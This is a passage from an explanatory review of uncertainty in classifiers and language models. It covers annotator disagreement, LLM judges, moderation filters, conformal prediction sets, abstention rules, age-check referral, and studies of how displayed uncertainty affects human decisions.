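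They also compared how well each reading separates right labels from wrong ones. The results are averages for Qwen3-32B over four datasets with one correct label per item.

| Reading | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one | Expected calibration error | Cost relative to a plain label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 28.3% | 1 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 23.5% | 1.7 |
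| Four repeated runs | 0.57 | 29.6% | 4 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the first column, so none of the three is a strong warning signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that agreement across repeated runs correlated with correctness slightly more than stated confidence did (0.31 versus 0.21). With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

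### Do the readings follow human disagreement?

A model's uncertainty about a text may not match how much people disagree about it. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset where three to five people marked the emotions in each comment. Four language models received the same 28 labels, including "neutral", and could choose several. Each model answered 40 times per comment, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the human votes.

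| Model | Distance from the votes (0 to 1, lower is better) | Correlation with the entropy of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |

No model could match so few votes perfectly, but RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, got twice the correlation, so the four language models missed some of the signal in the votes. RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat inflated because it had trained on comments from the same collection, possibly including some of the 2,000.

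GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.22 at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical, and no higher at temperature 1. Its signal therefore seems to come mostly from listing several emotions in one answer rather than from differences between runs.

The models did best on emotions that people name outright. For gratitude, where a comment often contains the word "thanks", the correlation between the models' rates and people's was 0.63 to 0.76. For realization, which a reader has to infer, it was 0.06 to 0.18. Qwen3-8B came closest to the votes, largely because it chose "neutral" more often than people did and so avoided big errors. It also had the smallest average error on a second dataset, where people rated emotion on numerical scales, and its ratings varied only about half as much as people's.

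Inoshita and colleagues conclude that models need training on the task, not greater size, to pick up human uncertainty. Their experiment supports the claim about training but can't support the one about size, because all four language models were small or low-cost versions.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models of different sizes that take video as well as text. They used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election, with human answers to five questions about each. People largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony. They agreed much less on whether it was intolerant, whether it was meant to entertain, and whether it encouraged reflection. For the first two questions, the researchers scored the models against the majority label. For the other three, they compared the share of "yes" answers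 a model gave over five runs with the share of people who answered "yes". Because they sorted by question rather than by post, the three disputed questions still include posts on which everyone agreed.

The 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 did about equally well on the agreed questions, but on intolerance the larger version had a squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the smaller one. Larger models didn't always do worse, though. The largest Qwen 2.5 VL model was the best of its family on four of the six measures for disputed questions.

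Ruiz and colleagues describe their score as a mean squared error between the two shares. If so, a program that reported 50% for every post would score at most 0.25, because it could never be more than 50 points off. All six models did worse than that on the question about entertainment, scoring between 0.26 and 0.38. Five runs of the same model evidently produced too many unanimous answers, often on the wrong side.

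Asking the model directly how people would label an input works better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would choose a label. They compared this with the models' answers when asked ten times which label most people would choose, on datasets about hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The stated share followed human disagreement more closely in 95% of 120 comparisons. The test favored the stated share, because a model that correctly predicts the majority label should give the same answer ten times however divided people are. Even so, it shows that developers who want to know how people would split should ask the model for that rather than for its confidence in its own label.

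The stated shares were still far from accurate. On hate speech, the best language model's correlation with human disagreement was 0.46, compared with 0.55 for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the votes. On chatbot replies, the best language model did better than DeBERTa, with a correlation of 0.23 compared with almost zero.

Ni and colleagues also tested models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained to reason using rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. On strongly disputed items, the R1 models matched the votes better than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of outputs that the researchers read, the R1 models' reasoning was mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Written reasoning usually helped the ordinary models, so it alone doesn't explain the R1 models' results. Training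 on questions with one right answer is a plausible cause, though the comparison can't prove it.

### Disagreement between models

Different models may disagree on a text even when repeated runs of one model agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. The models were released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5). The three researchers independently labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

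Disagreement here means the chance that two randomly drawn models give different labels, which is at most 0.5. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, it averaged 0.08 on texts they had labelled unanimously and 0.25 on texts that had split them. The other seven studies gave almost the same figures. An average of 0.25 is about what you would get if two of 13 models dissented, so the models disagreed clearly more on the disputed texts but were usually less divided than the researchers.

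This result looks more encouraging than the emotion study's, but the two are compatible. Yes-or-no questions are easier than choosing among 28 emotions, and two groups of texts can have clearly different averages even when the measure is unreliable for individual texts. The source of the disagreement also matters. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. When GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances, they were less accurate on the ones they disagreed about.

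Prompting one model to play several annotators is a poor substitute for real annotators. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tried this with profiles of real experts, including their dissertations, and got little variation. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models 50 past answers from the person they were meant to imitate. The imitations were weak and unstable, and training the models on that person's answers worked better.

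Better instructions remove some of the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the researchers and most of the recent models also rose. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer rules. A developer who finds that models disagree should therefore check the rules before concluding that the texts are ambiguous.

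### When a language model judges other systems

Developers also use language models to rate the output of other AI systems, for example for helpfulness or toxicity. They usually choose a judge by testing how often it matches human labels. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that one such judge scored 0.93 on conversation turns where five human labellers all agreed and about 0.76 on those where no label had a majority. The labellers were unanimous on only about a quarter of the turns, so the correct label was open to dispute for most of the test.

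When an item has more than one defensible label, a language model used as a judge can be marked wrong for choosing one that differs from the reference label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that developers should ask both people and the model for every label they find reasonable, then compare the lists.

Suppose a developer tests two judges on 100 comments. People find 60 plainly harmless, 10 plainly toxic and 30 open to either reading. When people have to choose one label for those 30, they choose "not toxic". Judge A also chooses "not toxic", but accepts no other label for them. Judge B accepts both labels, but chooses "toxic" when it has to pick one.

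| | Matches people when everyone gives one label | Matches people on whether "toxic" is a reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Judge B | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A platform that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs judge B, but the usual test would select judge A. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-label votes can't show which labels people find reasonable unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit, for instance by offering a "maybe" option.

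*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested eight language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the standard was people's single labels. When the standard was all reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that the usual method can select a judge up to 31% worse than the one selected by the paper's method.

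The toxicity ranking depends on an assumption, however. The original annotators each gave only one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to guess what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier analysis with five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best choice if that share was 20% or lower, and Mistral Small if it was 30% or higher. The example shows that the way annotators are asked can determine which system ranks first, but not that Mistral Small was the better judge.

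Rankings can also depend on which annotators vote. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) estimate each annotator's strictness and reliability from the votes, then give each response partial credit rather than the single grade a majority vote would give. They tested whether the ranking of systems stayed the same when they used votes from only some of the annotators. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with votes from 65 people, annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses, and majority voting gave the least stable ranking. On a dataset of abusive conversations with 78.4% unanimity, the choice of method made no difference, though there were only two systems to rank. On a small medical dataset, majority voting was slightly more stable.

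A stable ranking can still be wrong. The method assumes that each response has one true grade, which annotators report more or less reliably, so it may treat a minority view as an error when several grades are defensible. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't remove the instability either. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that such judges are inconsistent with their own earlier ratings.

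### Moderation and safety filters

A moderation filter determines whether a post stays up, and a safety filter determines whether a chatbot may answer a request. Both can turn a small difference in opinion into opposite outcomes. Suppose 55% of readers find each of 1,000 comments toxic, and 45% find each of another 1,000 toxic. A filter that predicts the majority view perfectly removes all of the first group and none of the second. It also treats the first group the same as threats that every reader would want removed.

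Training on the votes doesn't reliably solve this when each post has only a few. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) trained RoBERTa on about 42,000 posts with at most five votes each. Soft labels brought the classifier's scores slightly closer to the votes, but it generally remained confident on disputed posts. The paper therefore estimated the crowd's opinion separately, using models of individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. The classifier gave a label only if its scores were close to that estimate. On hate speech, this did about as well as existing methods, such as rejecting labels with low confidence. Under this rule, the classifier would still label a post if its scores and the crowd were both split 50–50, so the paper also tested versions that penalised uncertain scores.

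Some deployed filters give more than a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, alongside a yes-or-no flag. Qwen3Guard, an open safety filter that Alibaba released in 2025, has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". The platform can then send a borderline post to a moderator, or apply a cut-off and discard the score.

A score is also less useful when it is inaccurate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and another filter, WildGuard, were among the best at telling safe from unsafe text, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence substantially more often than the paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard. These tests use a single correct label per item, so they don't show whether the scores would drop on requests people disagree about.

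A platform that applies a cut-off also needs scores that mean the same thing in new settings. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a cut-off for a small safety filter on one dataset and sent every case that scored below it to a person or a stronger model. Without extra training for calibration, the same cut-off didn't carry over to new settings, such as checking an AI agent's actions. The filter without this training could still look accurate on the cases it decided, because it decided only a few easy ones and sent the rest for review.

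## Prediction sets, abstention and referral to a person

A platform that sends doubtful cases to a person can select them by setting a cut-off on the classifier's confidence score. The right cut-off depends on how serious mistakes are and how much reviews cost. The platform can also have the classifier list every plausible label and leave the choice to whoever reads the list. Conformal prediction, the best-known method for building such lists, comes with a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misread when inputs are ambiguous.

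### Building a prediction set

The simplest prediction set always contains the classifier's top three labels, so it is as long for a clear photograph as for a blurred one. Conformal prediction gives short sets for easy inputs and longer ones for hard inputs, and the developer chooses beforehand how often the set should contain the correct label. It works with any trained classifier:

1. The developer sets aside some labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
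2. For each case, the developer records the score that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. For a new case, the set contains every label that scores at least as high as the threshold.

Suppose a developer has nine held-out photographs and wants prediction sets that contain the correct label 80% of the time. The scores for the correct labels are 0.08, 0.31, 0.48, 0.62, 0.76, 0.84, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97. The allowed miss rate is 0.2, and 0.2 × (9 + 1) = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.31.

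| New photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Cat |
| Animal behind the hedge | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Cat, dog |
| Distant blur | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Cat, dog, fox |

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct label is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, from lowest to highest. The set misses the correct label only if that score is one of the lowest two, which happens two times in ten. So even a poor classifier's sets include the correct label 80% of the time, but they are longer.

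With a good classifier, the sets can be short. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) used a variant of the method on photographs of 20 kinds of object, taken from awkward angles. The classifier's top label was right 83.3% of the time. Sets averaging 1.68 labels contained the right one 94.1% of the time, almost as often as lists that always had three labels (95.0%). For Reddit comments with ten possible emotions, the top label was right only 67.2% of the time, and the sets averaged 2.49 labels and contained the right one 91.8% of the time.

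### What the guarantee covers

The share of cases in which the set contains the correct label is called coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees that

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied. This probability is an average over all the batches of held-out cases that the developer might have drawn, and any single batch can be unlucky. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, give the formula for this variation. For a target of 80%, it implies a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with nine held-out cases and 1.3 points with 999.

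The probability is also an average over new cases. If half of all photographs are clear and half are ambiguous, a developer can reach 90% by covering 99% of the clear ones and 81% of the ambiguous ones. So someone who reads "cat or dog" under the photograph of the hedge can't conclude that this list has a 90% chance of being right. Like calibration, coverage describes a collection of cases, and it can be lowest on the ambiguous inputs, where people most need the list.

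The same can happen to rare categories. If orchids make up 1% of the plants that people photograph, an app could leave the orchid out of every set and still reach 90% overall. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studied this problem on two photograph collections, one with 1,081 plant species and one with 8,142 species. In the plant collection, most of the threatened species have few photographs, so the sets are most likely to miss the plants that conservationists most want to find.

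Developers can guarantee coverage for every species by calculating a separate threshold for each. But at a target of 90%, a species with fewer than nine held-out photographs has to appear in every set, so an app with thousands of such species would produce lists too long to be useful. Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first divides each species' score by its share of the photographs. A common daisy that scores 0.60 and makes up 10% of the photographs gets 6, while a rare orchid that scores 0.03 and makes up 0.1% gets 30, so the orchid enters the set first. The second uses a threshold between the general one and the species' own. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%, although the coverage measured in tests stayed close to 90%.

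### When the held-out cases carry majority labels

The guarantee applies to the kind of label used in the held-out cases. Suppose that people split 60/40 between "cat" and "dog" on every photograph, and that the classifier gives those labels scores of exactly 0.60 and 0.40. If the developer keeps only majority labels, the correct label is always "cat", so the threshold is 0.60 and every set contains only "cat". These sets cover the majority label 100% of the time but a random person's label only 60% of the time, even if the developer asked for 90%. If the developer instead draws one person's label for each photograph, 40% of the labels are "dog". The threshold then falls to 0.40, and every set contains both labels.

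Prediction sets calibrated only on the top diagnosis can leave out others that doctors consider plausible. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, used 1,949 skin cases for which dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses out of 419 conditions. The researchers turned the rankings into a weight for each condition and first calibrated on the top condition alone, with a coverage target of 73%. The resulting sets contained only 62% of the dermatologists' weight on average, and some left out serious conditions, including melanoma, that the dermatologists had listed.

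Stutz and colleagues then made ten copies of each held-out case and drew a label for each copy according to the weights. Calibrating on these labels raised average coverage to the 73% target and increased the average set from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The drawback is that a doctor has to consider almost two more conditions per patient on average, but the earlier lists were shorter partly because they left out some of the dermatologists' opinions.

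The usual proof fails for this method because ten copies of one patient don't count as ten separate patients. The miss rate is only proven to stay within twice the chosen rate, so a coverage target of 73% guarantees only 46%, though coverage in practice stayed close to the target. A version that uses a second batch of held-out cases restores almost the full guarantee, and *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) approaches the same problem with a different statistical tool. Drawing one label per case keeps the full guarantee, but the result depends more on which labels are drawn. As with calibration, developers can manage with one person's vote per case if they don't replace it with the majority's.

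Even one suitable vote may be hard to get in specialist fields. Walls and colleagues applied the method to radio galaxies, which astronomers classify by shape and can't view from another angle to check. They concluded that the method is severely limited there because it is difficult to collect enough expert labels. The length of the sets was also only weakly correlated with another standard measure of uncertainty, so the two measures would often flag different galaxies. In medicine, sets that meet their target can still leave out a disease that all the experts overlooked.

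### When to abstain

A prediction set leaves the choice to someone else. A system that has to act needs a rule for when to answer and when to hand over the case. The standard one is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. It follows from comparing the expected loss from answering with the loss from handing over the case.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a referral costs 10 and a right answer costs nothing. If the classifier's top label is right with probability p, answering costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. At 95% confidence that is 5, so answering is cheaper than referral. At 80% it is 20, so referral is cheaper. The two are equal when 100 × (1 − p) = 10, or p = 0.90, and the classifier should therefore answer only above 90% confidence. In general, it should answer if

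p > 1 − (cost of a referral / cost of an error)

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of referral can vary by input, as it would if some cases needed a specialist and others a clerk. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. If the cut-off is 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

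Overconfidence matters when it puts a case on the wrong side of the cut-off for referral. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of 600 clear cases right and 75% of 400 ambiguous ones. If it is well calibrated, it reports average confidence of 98% on the clear cases and 75% on the ambiguous ones. If it is overconfident, it reports 99% and 92%. For now, assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Policy | Cases referred | Errors | Total cost |
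|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 112 | 11,200 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 90% cut-off, accurate confidence | 400 | 12 | 5,200 |
| 90% cut-off, overconfident scores | 0 | 112 | 11,200 |

The overconfident classifier never abstains, so its operator pays more than twice what they would if its confidence were accurate, and more than if people reviewed every case. Raising the cut-off to 95% would fix this, but the operator has to know that the scores are inflated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

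### Does a reviewer do any better?

Abstention helps only if the person who receives the case does better than the classifier would have. A person can often help with an unfamiliar input, such as the hairless cat. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a classifier may also be too simple to learn the true pattern, however much data it has, and people may recognise that pattern easily. But if the input itself is ambiguous, the reviewer has to hedge too.

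Suppose people split 70/30 on how to label a comment, and the platform sends it to a reviewer drawn at random from those people. The reviewer's label has a 58% chance (0.7² + 0.3²) of matching the label another random person would choose. A classifier that always gives the majority label has a 70% chance. Referral therefore makes the result worse and adds the cost of a reviewer. A majority vote of three reviewers still matches less often than the classifier.

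| How people split | Majority label matches another person | One reviewer matches | Majority of three reviewers matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 52% | 53% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 58% | 61% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 82% | 88% |

Chow's rule leads to the wrong decision here if the operator counts only the reviewer's time. The classifier is 70% confident, below the 90% cut-off, so the operator would refer the comment. But the reviewer will disagree with the next person 42% of the time, so the expected loss from referral is 52 (10 for the reviewer's time plus 42 for disagreement), compared with 30 for answering. Khurana and colleagues note that work on abstention usually assumes a fallback more accurate than the cut-off requires. That assumption is often false on ambiguous inputs.

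However, this objection assumes that the classifier can predict the majority label. In the 70/30 case, a reviewer picks that label 70% of the time, so the classifier is the better choice only if it picks it more often, and many classifiers don't. On the disputed sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, the classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained matched the majority label about 55% of the time at best. The vote shares that Baan and colleagues used imply that a random annotator, with no extra information, would match it about 75% of the time.

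Agreement with another random person may also be the wrong goal. If 1,000 comments each split readers 70/30 in favour of removal, following the majority label removes all of them, while sending each comment to one reviewer removes about 700. Someone who thinks the minority should have some influence might prefer the second result. But two people who post the same comment could then get opposite decisions, depending on which reviewer happens to see it.

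Referral is easier to justify when it changes what the decision-maker knows or can do. The reviewer may have new information, such as a biopsy result or the rest of the conversation. More time or expertise can also help if the first labellers disagreed because they were hurried or inexperienced. There may also be a safer action that works under either label. The vet with the animal from behind the hedge doesn't need a second opinion on whether it is a cat or a dog if another drug is safe for both. The set "cat or dog" is more useful to the vet than the label "cat" because the vet then knows the drug must be safe for both animals.

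### The case for a single label

If referral brings none of these benefits, the classifier should usually give the majority label. This is the strongest argument for a classifier that never expresses uncertainty, especially when mistakes do little harm. With two possible labels, the top one always has a probability of at least 50%, so under Chow's rule the classifier never refers a case if a referral is at least half as bad as an error. For example, asking a user where an advertising email belongs may take as much of their time as moving it out of the wrong folder would.

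Referral also costs more as volume grows. A platform that receives 10 million posts a day and refers 2% of them has 200,000 to review. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. The share referred can be far higher than 2% on disputed inputs. Khurana and colleagues tested abstention on 312 pairs from ChaosNLI, measuring how many a classifier could answer while staying 90% accurate. With an ordinary confidence cut-off, it could answer only 8% of them. Their best method, which estimates how the crowd would vote, raised this to 36%, which would still leave almost two-thirds for people to review.

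Some decisions can't wait for a person. A car that detects something in the road has to brake or not, and a shop has to accept or decline a card payment while the customer stands at the till. Uncertainty can still affect these decisions through the threshold, as in tumour screening, so a car can brake at a low probability of a pedestrian without reporting any doubt. Storing the confidence score with each decision takes almost no extra resources and lets the operator check later whether the mistakes were concentrated in the doubtful cases.

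### Age checks that ask for documents near the limit

Age estimation is a deployed example of referral that brings in new information. Websites and shops use software that estimates a person's age from a selfie to decide whether the person is old enough. A face that looks close to the age limit is an ambiguous input, because careful people would disagree about whether it belongs to a 17-year-old or an 18-year-old. Many systems therefore have a buffer around the limit. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on an Australian government trial, describes a service for adults that accepts people whose estimated age is 21 or over, rejects those estimated at under 15, and asks the rest for further proof, such as an identity document. The document gives a date of birth, whereas a second look at the face would mostly repeat the guess.

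The trial reported the share of people of each true age who passed a check for being at least 13 or at least 16, and these figures show why a margin is necessary.

| True age | Passed the 13+ check | Passed the 16+ check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The 16+ check let through nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and wrongly turned away 14% of 16-year-olds. The trial excluded two systems from these results because they had performed consistently badly, so the results for all systems are worse. The report's text gives lower rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds than its table does.

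The trial's figures don't support its claim that errors become negligible beyond its recommended margin of two to three years. The 13+ check passed 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds, though the trial describes both ages as reliably rejected. By a rough calculation, raising the 16+ cut-off to an estimated age of 19 would still let about a third of 15-year-olds through without a document, if their age estimates follow a bell curve with the spread that the trial reports. These figures pool several systems, and the best would do better, but a margin of three years looks too small for the average one.

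The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests wider margins. In its "Challenge 25" test, anyone whose estimated age is below 25 has to prove their age in another way. A false positive is someone under the legal age whose estimated age is 25 or higher, and who therefore passes without further proof. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in the May 2026 results was 0.017, or about one underage person in 60. The drawback of the wide margin is that every 20-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly has to show a document.

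A margin also works only if the service uses it. Of the 13 companies in the Australian trial, seven offered a fallback to identity documents and six let the customer adjust the margin. Some services didn't know how to set it, and some systems gave only a yes or no by default, without showing how close the estimate was to the limit, which the service needed to know to refer doubtful cases.

### Who bears the cost of abstention

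Abstention can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested age-estimation software for NIST on about eleven million photographs and found that accuracy depended strongly on sex and region of birth, among other things. The Australian trial found more false positives among people with darker skin, and lower accuracy near the age limits for women and for people who were not white. If the software overestimates a group's ages, more of that group's children pass unchecked. If it underestimates them, more of the group's adults have to show documents, and those without a passport or driving licence may be shut out.

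Forcing the system to refer every group equally often wouldn't solve this, because it would then have to answer more of the cases it is least sure about. Operators can instead compare referral rates and final decisions across groups, improve the training data where they differ, and accept several kinds of proof. This requires them to track what happens after a referral, since a group that waits a day for the right answer is much better off than one that never gets an answer.

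Prediction sets can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even when they cover every group equally. Suppose that, without help, users label 70% of photographs correctly for each of two groups. A developer then gives them sets that contain the right label 90% of the time for each group. For one group, the sets have a single label, which users accept, so they are right 90% of the time. For the other, the sets have three labels, and users find the right one in four out of five sets that contain it, so they are right 72% of the time. Accuracy rises for both groups, but it now differs by 18 points. Equal coverage is therefore a poor test of fairness on its own, and developers should also measure set sizes and the accuracy of the final decisions.

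Referral can also overwhelm the reviewers. A team that can give 100 cases ten minutes each has two and a half minutes per case if the system sends 400, which removes the extra time that justified the referrals. Chow's rule can account for overload through a higher cost per referral. If that cost rises from 10 to 25, the confidence cut-off for referral falls from 90% to 75%. A simpler policy is to send only as many cases as the team can handle properly, starting with those where a review is likely to help most. Often these are not the cases with the lowest confidence, since a second reader may add nothing on a 50/50 comment.

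An institution could pretend to be uncertain to avoid serving people. A lender that doesn't want customers from a certain district could mark their applications as doubtful, send them for manual review and leave them there without ever formally rejecting them. Calibration offers a partial check. If the lender's model reports 60% confidence on these applications but its predictions turn out to be right 95% of the time, the stated doubt is false. However, this check requires outcomes, and people who never receive a loan can't repay it or default. An auditor could rerun the model on the stored applications and compare its confidence with what the lender recorded, or require the lender to decide a random sample of the doubtful applications promptly. A deadline for every referred case would also help, because the lender would have to give a decision that the applicant could challenge.

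## How stated uncertainty affects people's decisions

The third premise is that people make better decisions when they see a classifier's uncertainty. The most direct way to test this is to show some people only the classifier's label and others the same label with its uncertainty, then compare both groups' answers with the truth. Few experiments have done this, and most of those found little or no difference between the groups.

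Advice can improve a person's accuracy if they follow it more often or choose better when to follow it. Suppose a person and a classifier sort the same 100 photographs into cats and dogs. Both are right on 60, only the classifier is right on 20, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on 30, and the person's final accuracy depends on which answer the person chooses for each of those.

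| What the person does when the classifier disagrees | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 70% |
| Switches half the time, at random | 75% |
| Always switches | 80% |
| Switches on 18 of the 20 where the classifier is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong | 86% |

In a task with two labels, someone who switches at the same rate s whether the advice is right or wrong ends up with

final accuracy = own accuracy + s × (classifier's accuracy − own accuracy)

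People who can't tell when to switch from their own answer to the classifier's will, on average, be no more accurate than the better of the two. Stated uncertainty could help them beat both by showing them when to switch. But if it only makes them switch less often, it lowers their accuracy whenever the classifier is better than they are.

### Plain labels, scores and lists

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people for three tasks. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or sorted a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 types, such as athlete or political party. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set, a list of labels that is shorter when the model's confidence is higher. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally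 often. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations (the typical spread in accuracy between participants). On the emotion task, people with conformal sets had an accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed lists.

The trial had no group that saw a single label, so it can't show whether either list is better than one label. The model's own accuracy gives a rough idea. Its top label was right 83.3% of the time on the photographs, and every group did better than that, including the people without help. The model was more accurate than every group on the emotions (67.2%) and the names (91.1%), so an operator who cared only about accuracy would have done better there to use its top label alone.

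The lists also hid the model's top-ranked label, which a single-label prediction would have shown, so participants who wanted to copy the model's answer from a set of three had to guess. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one label, so much of the benefit came from people learning when the model was confident.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, with 1,000 labels to choose from. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the model's top label with its confidence score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. The researchers altered three-quarters of the photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost, and classed photographs as hard or easy by how badly the model did on them.

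| Photographs | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Altered and hard, about 30 labels per set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered and hard, about 91 labels per set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The sets did well on the hard altered photographs partly because the top label was wrong on 19 of the 20 used. On altered photographs that were easy for the model, people got 90% right with the top label and 80% with sets. Calculating roughly from these figures, sets would beat the top label on altered photographs only if more than about a third of the photographs were hard. In the experiment, half were. In the last row of the table, people without any help did as well as those with sets, so no form of the model's advice helped them.

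*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain label with a label plus the probability of every possible answer. Each group had 20 people, who answered ten questions with advice that was right on six. On visual puzzles, people got 24.6% right without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help, depending on its form. The group shown probabilities did best, but the differences between the forms of help could be due to chance. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people scored 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% without.

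The LSAT result shows how extra scepticism can cancel itself out. People with probabilities corrected 35.0% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the label. But they also followed only 55.0% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%. Both rates moved by 7.5 points, and because the AI was right more often than wrong, the net effect was slightly negative:

0.4 × 7.5 − 0.6 × 7.5 = −1.5 points

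On the visual puzzles, people missed useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues took the answers from the group shown probabilities and replaced them with the AI's top label wherever its probability was well above the second-highest. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the researchers devised it after the experiment, so a new test might show a smaller gain.

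These results fit an earlier study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, which tested confidence scores as an aid to joint decisions. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the scores helped people judge when to trust the model but weren't enough to improve the decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other displays.

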